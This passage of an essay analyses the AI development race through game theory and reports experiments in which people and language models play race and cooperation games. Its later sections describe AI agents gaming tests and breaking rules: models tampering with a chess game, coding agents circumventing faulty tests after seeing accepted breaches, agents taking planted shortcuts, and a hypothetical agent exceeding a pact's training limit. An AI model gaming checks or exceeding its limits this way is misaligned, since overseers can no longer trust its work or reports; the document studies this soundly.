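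In theory, the agreement would still unravel from the end if the companies knew which month was the last, but they could leave the end date open. A more serious problem for AI is that instalments protect a player only if each one is small. If AGI were close, a month's head start might decide the race.

The parties also have to promise something they can observe. A firm usually pays salespeople for sales because it can't measure their effort, and Schelling notes that the bargain then depends on something other than what the parties care about. An AI pact would have the same weakness, because its members would want to limit danger but would probably have to limit computing power instead. That leaves room for loopholes like the one Alpha found by combining smaller models.

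### Paying a rival to hold back

When Alpha holds back, Beta gains 2 by pressing ahead (5 instead of 3) and Alpha loses 3 (0 instead of 3). Both would therefore be better off if Alpha paid Beta 2.1 to hold back. The economist Ronald Coase is famous for the idea that people who can bargain freely will find such deals. If each company promises the other 2.1 for holding back, the payments cancel out when both do so, and each gets 3. A company that presses ahead alone gets only 2.9. With these promises, holding back is again the dominant strategy.

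However, the companies may not want to make these offers. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) studies a game with two stages. The players first announce offers of payment that depend on everyone's moves, and then they choose their moves. Bargaining costs nothing, everyone knows all the payoffs, and the courts enforce every offer. Even so, two players often fail to reach the result with the highest total payoff.

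In the example, Alpha can do better than paying Beta 2.1. It can offer Beta 1.1 for holding back and then press ahead itself. Beta knows that Alpha will press ahead, so it prefers 1.1 to the 1 it would get from a race. Alpha gets 5 less 1.1, which is 3.9.

Beta's own offer of 2.1 for Alpha's restraint doesn't prevent this, because Alpha can cancel the offer by promising to return the money. Beta can do the same to Alpha. Each company can therefore guarantee itself nearly 4, but no pair of moves gives them more than 6 in total. It follows from Jackson and Wilkie's results that no settled pair of offers can lead to mutual restraint.

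The result reverses if pressing ahead alone is worth 4 instead of 5. A player who paid its rival to hold back while it pressed ahead would then keep only about 3, no more than it gets from mutual restraint. Jackson and Wilkie show that side payments can support cooperation in this case. By the same reasoning, side payments can support cooperation in Alpha and Beta's first prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3. A player there would have to pay 2 for the rival's restraint and would keep 5, less than the 6 it gets when both hold back. Whether side payments help depends on how much a player gains by racing alone.

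Side payments can also undermine a good outcome. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two players start with an equilibrium worth 2 to each, which is the highest total available. Once they can offer payments, each can steer play towards a different outcome that gives it 3 and the other nothing, so the original outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

The result for three or more players is much more hopeful. Suppose Alpha promises to pay everyone else a large fine if it presses ahead. If Beta is the only other player, Beta can cancel the fine by promising to refund it. If a third party would also receive the fine, Beta has to refund twice as much as it receives, which is too expensive, so Alpha's commitment holds. The third party needs no stake in the game and only has to hold the money. With its help, the players can sustain any definite choice of moves that leaves everyone at least as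 well off as in some equilibrium of the original game.

This assumes the third party doesn't take sides. If it joined Beta, the two could undo Alpha's commitment together, much as Schelling's seller could buy off the holder of the bet. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that players could instead sign a joint contract that rules out any further contracts. Players could also take turns making offers. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that, in one sense, this can sustain more efficient outcomes than making offers at the same time.

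Governments and AI companies might find it awkward to pay each other in cash. Schelling describes how they could link two negotiations instead. Suppose two safety projects each cost 3, and each is worth 2 to Alpha and 4 to Beta. Alpha wouldn't pay for either, so Beta pays for both. But if Beta can credibly threaten to drop both projects unless Alpha takes on one of them, Alpha will pay 3 for benefits worth 4, and Beta's costs will fall from 6 to 3 without either paying the other.

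### Choosing a policy instead of a move

Alpha's promise to copy Beta was a policy for responding to Beta's move. The game theorist Nigel Howard built a theory around such policies in his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*. He used the term *metagame* for a game in which players choose policies.

Alpha has four possible policies towards Beta: always hold back, always press ahead, copy Beta, or do the opposite. If Beta can respond to Alpha's policy in turn, it has two possible moves for each of the four, which gives it 16 possible policies. One is to hold back if Alpha's policy is to copy, and otherwise to press ahead.

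If Beta has this policy and Alpha copies, both hold back and each gets 3. If Alpha switches to always pressing ahead, Beta presses ahead too, and Alpha gets 1. If Alpha switches to either of its other policies, it holds back while Beta presses ahead, and gets 0. Beta can't gain by changing its policy either, because if Beta pressed ahead, Alpha would too. Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the metagame, although it isn't one in the original game.

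Imagining a policy doesn't give anyone a new move. Two companies that choose at the same time can't both respond to each other. And if Alpha's policy exists only in the minds of its managers, they can drop it as soon as they are sure that Beta will hold back. The metagame shows what would happen if each side could see the other's policy and rely on it, but not how they could reach that position.

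One way is to have computer programs choose the players' moves. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program equilibrium* (2011), credit the idea to another Howard, J. V. Howard, who published it in 1988. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz later developed it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where each player submits a program that will choose its move, and each program can read the text of the others. Alpha could submit a program that holds back if the other program is the same as itself and otherwise presses ahead.

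If Beta submits the same program, both hold back. If Beta submits anything else, Alpha's program presses ahead, and Beta gets 1 at most. Neither company can gain by changing its program, so they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any payoffs that the players can reach through independent choices, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to. The result resembles the folk theorem, but it doesn't require future rounds, because each program can react to a breach before anyone has moved.

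However, the programs have to match exactly. If Beta's programmer added a space or named a variable differently, Alpha's program would press ahead, even though the change didn't affect how Beta's program behaves. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025). They study programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that act alike are treated the same.

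Alpha's program could run Beta's, which would run Alpha's, and so on forever. Oesterheld had earlier found a way to prevent this, using a program that holds back outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the rival's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain stops after about 20 steps on average, and both hold back. A rival that always presses ahead exploits the program 5% of the time and faces a race the rest of the time. It gets 1.2 on average, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

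Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could model AI agents, as well as institutions that are transparent to each other. A company could publish a charter that requires it to pause whenever its rivals have adopted the same clause. But the theory assumes that the program each player reads is the one that will run, so the company would have to show that the charter governs its decisions and that no secret project operates outside it.

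Handing a decision to software doesn't always help its users. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) studies users who tell learning programs what they want and then let the programs play for them. Choosing what to tell the programs becomes a new game between the users. In one example, two users who misreport their payoffs both end up better off than if they had told the truth.

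In another, two competing firms each have a production cost of 1/2 per unit. If both report it truthfully to their own programs, each earns 1/36. If only one firm reports a lower cost of 3/8, it earns 1/32, because its program produces more and the rival's program cuts back. When both misreport, they settle on a reported cost of 2/5, produce too much, and earn only 1/50 each. Choosing what to tell their programs puts the firms in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by misreporting alone, but when both do it, both earn less than if they had told the truth.

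### What should we do?

Deposits, payments and programs all add something to the game, but *team reasoning* leaves the moves and payoffs as they are. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed its best-known versions. Gold and Sugden explain in *Theories of Team Agency* (2007) that a player in standard game theory asks "What should I do?", while a team reasoner asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of moves would be best for the group, and does their part.

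The strongest example for the theory is the game Hi-Lo. Suppose two companies must each choose one of two formats for sharing accident reports. If both choose the better format, each gets 3. If both choose the worse one, each gets 1, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Nearly everyone can see that both should choose the better format, and Gold and Sugden report that the overwhelming majority of people choose the better option in experiments.

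Standard game theory can't explain this apparently trivial choice. Alpha and Beta should each choose the better format if they expect the other to, but the same is true of the worse format. Both choosing the better format and both choosing the worse one are therefore Nash equilibria, and assuming that the players are perfectly rational doesn't rule out either. A team reasoner chooses the better format because the best thing for the two players to do is both choose it.

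Gold and Sugden argue that team reasoning differs from altruism because it changes who makes the decision rather than what the decision maker wants. Some critics suspect that the two are the same, and they can be hard to tell apart in the prisoner's dilemma, where enough altruism would also lead both companies to hold back. Gold and Sugden's argument rests on Hi-Lo, where altruism doesn't help. If each company cared about the total payoff, matching on the better format would be worth 6 and matching on the worse one 2, and both would still be equilibria.

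In their basic version, all the members must identify with the group, share a measure of its success, and know that a single combination of moves does best by that measure. All of this must also be common knowledge. If pressing ahead alone were worth 7 instead of 5, the highest total would come from one company pressing ahead while the other held back. The companies would then have two equally good plans, and they couldn't use the theory to choose between them.

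A team reasoner also needs a reliable team. If Alpha does its part while Beta thinks only of itself, Alpha gets 0. *The logic of team reasoning* (Sugden, 2003) deals with this by having a person commit to the team only if assured that the others have endorsed the same principle. AI companies would need more assurance than a rival's word alone, because a rival that intended to race would also have reason to claim it was committed to the team.

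### Does a new description change anything?

The economist Ken Binmore has long objected to arguments that cooperation is rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he holds that people who make these arguments analyse the wrong game. Payoffs already include everything a player cares about, so if Alpha would rather hold back when Beta does, out of loyalty to the group for example, the companies were never in a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, pressing ahead is better for each company whatever the other does, and describing the game differently doesn't change that.

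Gold and Sugden would reply that a table of payoffs shows what each player wants as an individual, but not whether the players will act as individuals. Two people can agree on every payoff and still reason differently if one asks what he should do and the other asks what the two of them should do together.

Binmore has the stronger argument about the prisoner's dilemma. A company that holds back for the sake of the group and gets 0 has either made a mistake or cared about something the payoff table left out. But his objection doesn't apply to Hi-Lo or the stag hunt. Those games can have two equilibria even when the payoffs are exactly right, so how players think about the game can determine which one they reach. In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) argue that players who identify with a group can rationally choose the outcome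 that is best for everyone.

This makes it even more important which game AI developers are in. If Katzke and Futerman are right that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, developers could help end it by seeing it as a shared problem. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, they need something that changes the payoffs.

### When players see different games

A new description of the game can also correct a mistake. A company that learns that rushing is more dangerous than it thought may find it is in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore could readily accept this, since the old payoffs were wrong.

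Mistakes about a rival are harder to correct. In 1977, the researcher Peter Bennett introduced the idea of a *hypergame*, in which each player has its own picture of the game and may not realise that the others have different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes players as having incomplete information when they are unsure of the structure of their game. Such players can at least weigh up the possibilities, whereas a player in a hypergame may be quite sure of a picture that is wrong.

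Suppose Alpha and Beta both have the payoffs of the earlier stag hunt, in which a player gets 6 if both hold back, 5 if it presses ahead alone, 3 if both press ahead, and 1 if it holds back alone. Each would hold back if the other did. But each believes that the other is in a prisoner's dilemma and will press ahead no matter what, so each presses ahead to get 3 instead of 1. Each then sees the other press ahead, as it expected, so neither discovers that it was wrong about the other.

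Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it can encourage competitors to cut corners on safety and help start a race. They recommended describing AI development as a shared priority instead.

The stag hunt shows how talk could do this. With these payoffs, Alpha should hold back if it is at least two thirds sure that Beta will too. Suppose Alpha is 75% sure. It expects a payoff of 4.75 from holding back and 4.5 from pressing ahead, so it holds back. Then Beta's leaders give speeches about winning the AI race, and Alpha's confidence falls to 60%. Alpha now expects 4 from holding back and 4.2 from pressing ahead, so it starts to race, although neither company's payoffs have changed.

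Speeches can also change the payoffs. Schelling observed that governments sometimes stir up public opinion before a negotiation so that they can't make concessions afterwards. A leader who has promised voters to win the AI race would lose face by slowing down. If losing face lowers the leader's payoff by 2, holding back together falls from 6 to 4 and holding back alone from 1 to −1. Pressing ahead is then better whether the rival holds back (5 against 4) or presses ahead (3 against −1), so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma.

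Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is convincing for rivals who are close to the line between trust and fear. It is weaker if the developers are already in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would race however anyone described it. Friendly talk may not undo the damage either. In the stag hunt, a company that has decided to press ahead gets 5 if its rival holds back and 3 if its rival also presses ahead, so it too would say that it wanted to cooperate, and its rival can't learn much from the words alone. Alarming talk may therefore be easier to believe than reassuring talk, unless the reassurance comes with something that a company planning to press ahead would be reluctant to offer, such as a deposit or an inspection.

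### Who sets the rules for changing the rules?

The failure of the unconditional deposits suggests an answer to Schwartz. Smart players may stay in a silly game because choosing a better one is also a game, and they may be stuck in that one too. Hedges quotes his colleague Viktor Winschel's version of the problem: "What's the constitution for changing the constitution?" If players try to improve the game of choosing, they face another choice, and so on.

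Hedges's slides pair this question with Article V of the US Constitution, which lets two thirds of both houses of Congress propose amendments that the states must then ratify. Article V applies to itself, so Americans could use it to change how they amend their Constitution. This avoids an endless series of constitutions, but doesn't explain why anyone accepts Article V.

Before 1789, the Articles of Confederation required every state to agree to any change to them. The framers of the Constitution ignored this requirement and declared that the Constitution would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. This broke the old rules, but it succeeded because enough people went along with it, as the majority in the House of Commons went along with Brand.

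In 1982, the philosopher Peter Suber invented a game called Nomic to explore such questions. Each move is a proposal to change the rules, which the players then vote on. Players can amend the initial rules that are "mutable" directly, at first by a unanimous vote and later by a majority. To amend an "immutable" rule, they must first vote unanimously to make it mutable. They can do this even to the rule that requires unanimity. After an hour or two, the players may be following rules that hardly resemble the ones they started with.

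One of Nomic's immutable rules requires players to obey all the rules in force. But a player who wasn't already willing to follow rules would have no reason to follow that one. However many levels of rules there are, the highest depends on what the players are willing to do. In Muthoo and Shepsle's terms, the levels end in the full game, which contains everything the players can physically do. The rules hold there because of how each player expects the others to respond and whatever sense of duty the players have.

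An AI pact would need a procedure for changing its terms, and the members would have to choose that procedure without an agreed way of making the choice. They would probably find this easiest before anyone knew who would be ahead when the rules changed, because a company already in the lead would want a veto, while one catching up would want a majority vote.

Players may not do better when they can choose their own rules. They might move towards games that reward cooperation, or use their new power against one another, as in Jackson and Wilkie's model. Constant change could also make it hard to learn how to cooperate at all. Zhong, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional preferences in the laboratory*, designed an experiment to test whether groups can guide themselves to cooperation when players choose both how to act within an economic game and which game to play.

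The published abstract describes the experiment's design but gives no results, so it doesn't yet support either answer. Even a good result wouldn't settle the question for the AI race, because the players in the experiment choose from games that the researchers offer them. Companies and states would have to invent the alternatives themselves, agree on what each one meant, and find a way to stop anyone from going back to the old game.

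## How do people and AI systems act when they are put in these games?

The payoffs in models of the AI race are guesses, but in an experiment researchers can set the payoffs and watch what players do. They have run these experiments with people and with language models.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the safe-or-unsafe race with people. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them one and a half steps and earned more points. In each round, both players got 1 point if both were safe and 2 points if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the rival got 0.6.

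The race ended at random, after nine rounds on average. The player in the lead won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A winner could still lose every point in a setback, a risk that players who finished behind didn't face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

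The maximum greatly affects what players can expect to earn. These are the expected points for a player who makes the same move in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With a maximum of 10%, the game is a deadlock, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. With 60% or 90%, it is a stag hunt.

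Fernández Domingos and Han found that people did not play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. Players chose the unsafe move 56.4% of the time with the higher maximum and 55.8% with the lower one. Their willingness to take risks, measured before the race by their choices between safer and riskier gambles, did not predict how they played either. The researchers had registered both questions before collecting any data. The main regressions covered 338 people in 172 pairs.

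People had a reason to take some risks, even though two players who were always unsafe could expect only 7 points each. The table leaves out players who mix safe and unsafe moves, and mixing can raise a player's expected score. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum chance of a setback is 90%. A player who plays unsafe once and then safe beats an always-safe rival by half a step. The chance of a setback is only 10%, so the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe in every round.

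Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player can earn more by losing narrowly. A player who starts safe and then plays unsafe stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 points over nine rounds at no risk, while one who keeps level can expect only 6.8. Some unsafe moves were therefore sensible, so the share of unsafe moves is a poor measure of recklessness. In a real race, losing narrowly would not protect the loser if the winner's system could harm everyone.

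After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the version with a maximum of 10%. People played unsafe 64% of the time in this version, more than in the other two. However, about 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The three versions showed no clear difference in a regression that allowed for participants' backgrounds and for partners influencing each other.

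### Copying a rival and catching up

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not set out to test. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had. Among players who had just played safe themselves, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. A difference that size would turn a 45% chance, for example, into about 60%.

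Matching an opponent's move resembles the reciprocity that can sustain restraint in a repeated game, but players may have had other reasons for it. An unsafe opponent gains half a step on a safe player, so matching also keeps the gap from growing. The choices alone don't show whether players wanted to punish their rivals or keep up with them.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each further step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of unsafe play. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, if anything.

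Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence because anyone who tests enough relationships will find some by chance. If a researcher ran 20 independent tests and none of the relationships was real, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The result about opponents, with a p-value of 0.002, would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 tests, but the result about falling behind would not after a correction for even two.

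But the result about opponents also depends on the method of analysis. If some pairs settle into unsafe play together, each player's moves will predict the other's even when neither is reacting to the other. In a second analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han let each pair have its own level of unsafe play. The odds of a player choosing unsafe were then only 1.3 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. A better test would use a computer opponent that played unsafe at random times.

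### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe least often, at 17%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human rate of 56%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

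The models also responded differently to the risk of a setback. The table gives the unsafe rates for people and five of the models. The human figures exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
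| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models raced more than people did, but they slowed down more as the risk grew. Claude Opus 5 reacted even more strongly, playing unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. That is close to the highest-earning pattern for two copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano looks the most cautious of the models. It stayed cautious even when the maximum risk was 10%, although two unsafe players would have earned slightly more.

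People's play varied much more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. Matching the human average, as GPT-5.4-nano did, is therefore weak evidence that a model plays as people do.

It isn't clear how well the seven models understood the race. People had to pass a comprehension test before they could play. Pham and colleagues wrote a similar test for models, but gave it to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but we can't confirm that from their moves alone.

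Changing the description of a game could change how an AI model played it, even when the rules stayed the same. Pham and colleagues told Qwen eight different stories about the same game. In a story about technology, it never played unsafe at any level of risk, while in some others it did so up to a third of the time. They also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different play from an abstract version of the game when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. Qwen failed the comprehension test for these versions, so the changes in its play probably had little to do with strategy.

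Instructions about character had an even larger effect. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambles, had almost no connection with how they played.

Races with three to five players show why the effect of falling behind is hard to study. Without a description of its executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. With the boldest descriptions, it played unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suggest that the order reversed because unsafe moves put a player in the lead, so the leaders are often the players who were already inclined to take risks. The human results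 have the same problem, because players' positions depended on their own earlier moves.

### Does the story matter more than the payoffs?

The race is only one game, and it uses the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Cobben and colleagues instead used 1,535 scenarios based on the public catalogue of AI risks that they had sorted by game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. They had 15 models each play both sides of the scenarios and counted how often the two choices produced the highest total payoff.

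| Game | Scenarios | How often models reached the jointly best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict (both do best by cooperating) | 28 | 100% |
| Coordination (both need to choose the same option) | 180 | 80% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% |
| Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but prefer different options) | 141 | 47% |

The overall rate was 61%, and individual models ranged from 33% to 87%. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the jointly best outcome 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast reached it 2% of the time.

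On average, the models reached the best outcome only 10 percentage points more often in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas. In theory, the gap should be much larger, because a player in a stag hunt who trusts the other side has no reason to defect. GPT-5.2 reached the best outcome less often in stag hunts (31%) than in prisoner's dilemmas (59%). So even if the AI race is a stag hunt, putting capable models in charge would not guarantee restraint.

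The way a game was presented again affected play. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, models reached the jointly best outcome 10.6 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium move in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

Numbers may make models selfish, or the stories may have given the models more to care about. For example, a scenario about autonomous weapons involves civilians who might die, and a model that limits the weapons to protect them is responding to something that isn't in the payoff table. As Binmore would point out, that model may not have been in a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment can't separate the two interpretations, because the stories changed both how the game looked and what was at stake.

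The order of the options also mattered in coordination games, where some of the apparent skill was a habit of choosing whichever option came first. When the order varied at random, so that the two sides could no longer match by both picking the first option, success fell by 10.5 points.

Cobben and colleagues then tested five changes to the rules with six models. A trusted mediator who recommended a move to each side helped most, raising the rate of jointly best outcomes from 62% to 93%. Binding contracts helped least, adding only 3 percentage points. Each change was described in the prompt, so the experiment tested how models respond to being told about a mediator or a contract. Following good advice is also easier than finding a good solution, and the mediator may have helped partly because models readily follow instructions.

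In chicken, contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and letting the two sides only exchange messages raised it to 26%. Models that learned the other side would give way often went straight ahead, which is the best response to such a rival, but both sides had received the same assurance. A promise of restraint can therefore be dangerous if it leads each side to press ahead.

### Repetition and contracts among models

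*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cooperate when the rules give them a selfish reason to. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and three others in which individual and joint interests conflict. Six models played against one another, each told to earn as many points as possible for itself.

In a single round, five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added rules under which cooperation can be an equilibrium. The table shows the models' average earnings, scaled so that 0% is what they would earn if everyone defected and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

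| Rules | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| One round, no added rules | 7% |
| New partner each round, with a record of the partner's past games and of those partners' games | 23% |
| New partner each round, with a record of the partner's past games only | 32% |
| Same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts that set payments for each move | 80% |

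Repetition worked much as the theory suggests. In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%, and the experiment used 80%. Models often explained that cooperating served their own interests, and they rarely appealed to fairness or social norms.

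Reputation increased cooperation much less than meeting the same partner again, although in theory a detailed enough record could also support full cooperation. Giving models more history made the result worse. The benefit of meeting the same partner again is mildly encouraging for AI companies, since they face the same few rivals for years. But no move in these games lets a player win outright and stop playing, and the possibility of such a win is the main reason repetition may fail to sustain cooperation in the race to AGI.

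Contracts worked well in *CoopEval*, although Jackson and Wilkie had found that offers of payment often fail between two players. The difference is probably due to how the contracts were made. Models proposed contracts, voted on them, and could reject the winning proposal, so none had to make a one-sided promise that a rival could exploit. The experimenters' software also enforced every contract, which no court does for rival states.

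Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. Without added rules, the more cooperative models disappeared and average earnings fell from 7% to 2%. When the games were repeated, average earnings rose from 59% to 99%. So competition between models can spread either selfishness or cooperation, depending on which one the rules reward.

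Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 69% to 71.5% for Anthropic's four most advanced models in the study and 1.5% to 6.3% for OpenAI's two newest small models. People cooperate about 37% of the time in comparable one-round experiments. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected like the others when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points, so the instruction probably has a large effect.

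Recent models seem to identify when they lose nothing by cooperating. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time in a harmony game. In the study's main game, they adjusted their cooperation to their partner's strategy more than older models did.

### Do AI agents keep to the rules they are given?

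In all these experiments, software limited the models to a fixed list of moves. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and work with little supervision, often has other options. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models told to beat a strong chess program tampered with the game.

A larger set of experiments shows more clearly when agents break an explicit rule. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Vaid forbade the agents to get round the tests and told them to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task as specified, so they always had an honest alternative.

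The main experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When it worked alone, it broke the rule 7% of the time. The rate changed sharply with what it learned about how others would treat a breach:

| What the agent saw | How often it broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A message that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's breach, after an AI reviewer had checked it and nearly always rejected it | 34% |
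| A teammate's breach, marked as accepted and then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's breach, marked as accepted | 94% |

These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the rate ranged from 4% to 94% under the same rule. Together, the experiments come close to testing what happens when the enforcement changes and the rule does not. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the response to a breach seems to have mattered far more than the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, in contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's breach accepted.

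Approval may be only part of the explanation, because a teammate's breach also showed agents a solution that worked, and many copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it. Both influences probably contributed, since agents copied the same breach much more often when it was labeled "accepted". The effect does not depend on having teammates, because the message about acceptance was enough to raise the rate of breaches among agents working alone.

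When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents still copied a breach if the system had left it unmarked, and 82% copied it if the system had already marked it as accepted. Objections seem to work best before a breach becomes normal practice. The same may be true for members of an AI pact when a rival gradually exceeds a limit.

Other measurements cover agents that pass a test without properly doing the task, whether or not they break an explicit rule. *SpecBench* (2026) uses 30 programming tasks, from small tools to a whole operating system kernel. The leading agents passed nearly all the tests they could see, but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap was larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a sign of gaming the tests, but it could also come from ordinary mistakes, which smaller models presumably make more often.

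*BAITBENCH* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by planting optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Across all models and tasks, judges decided the agent had taken an improper shortcut 57.1% of the time. The rate varied from 16.3% in one kind of task to 82.5% in another. It also depended on what counted as improper, since the judges counted looking at the answers only if the final solution relied on them.

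### Breach, loophole or misunderstanding?

Vaid's experiments fit Muthoo and Shepsle's definition of rule breaking well, because the agents made a possible move that their instructions forbade. But the agents' records contained the label "accepted", so an agent could have concluded that accepted practice had replaced the written rule, as drivers do with speed limits. Some agents gave this reason in writing, including one that wrote that, judging by past records, the approach "was deemed acceptable". Such remarks are weaker evidence than the effect of changing the label, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its choice.

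An agent might also satisfy a faulty test because it assumes that the test is right and that it has misread the problem. Vaid checked this by adding a note admitting that the test was faulty. Among agents that had seen an accepted breach, the note cut the breach rate from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Misunderstanding may therefore explain a good part of GPT-4.1's behaviour and much less of Luna's.

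The shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* are closer to loopholes if the agent is told to get a high score and its instructions don't rule out the shortcut. An agent that misunderstood the purpose of the task should take fewer shortcuts once that purpose is made clearer. But a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate of shortcuts by only about 6 percentage points, so the lack of a reminder was probably not why most of these agents took them.

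Chess is harder to classify. A person told to win a chess match knows that the rules of chess are part of the instruction, and Suits would add that nobody can win by breaking them. A model might treat winning as the whole task and the board as one more thing it can change. Whether that is a breach depends on whether the instruction implicitly included the rules of chess. The simplest test would be to state the rules and see whether the tampering stopped.

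### From players to companies and states

Participants in the race experiment with human players risked a few pounds, while a company that breaks an AI pact would risk lawsuits, the loss of staff and perhaps a catastrophe. The participants also couldn't talk to their rivals, sign agreements or ask a government to step in. Because a setback hurt only the winner, the experiment couldn't show whether people hold back when their own haste endangers everyone, as it does in most of the models in which rivals restrain each other.

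Language models are even less reliable as substitutes for governments. If one sentence about an executive's attitude to risk can change a model's rate of unsafe play by 98 percentage points, the behavior of a model playing China or the United States may mainly reflect how the researcher described that country. The results also come from particular model versions, which developers soon replace.

Evidence about AI agents matters more directly when companies use those agents to do their work. Suppose Alpha's managers intend to keep a pact and tell their agents not to exceed its limit on training. An agent exceeds the limit anyway because it finds in the company's records that earlier runs slightly above the limit had gone ahead. Alpha's managers never chose to break the pact, but Beta sees only a training run that is too large. The pact would have to state whether a company is responsible for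 what its agents do, and Beta might start building before anyone had settled that question.

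## What happened when AI companies called for a joint slowdown?

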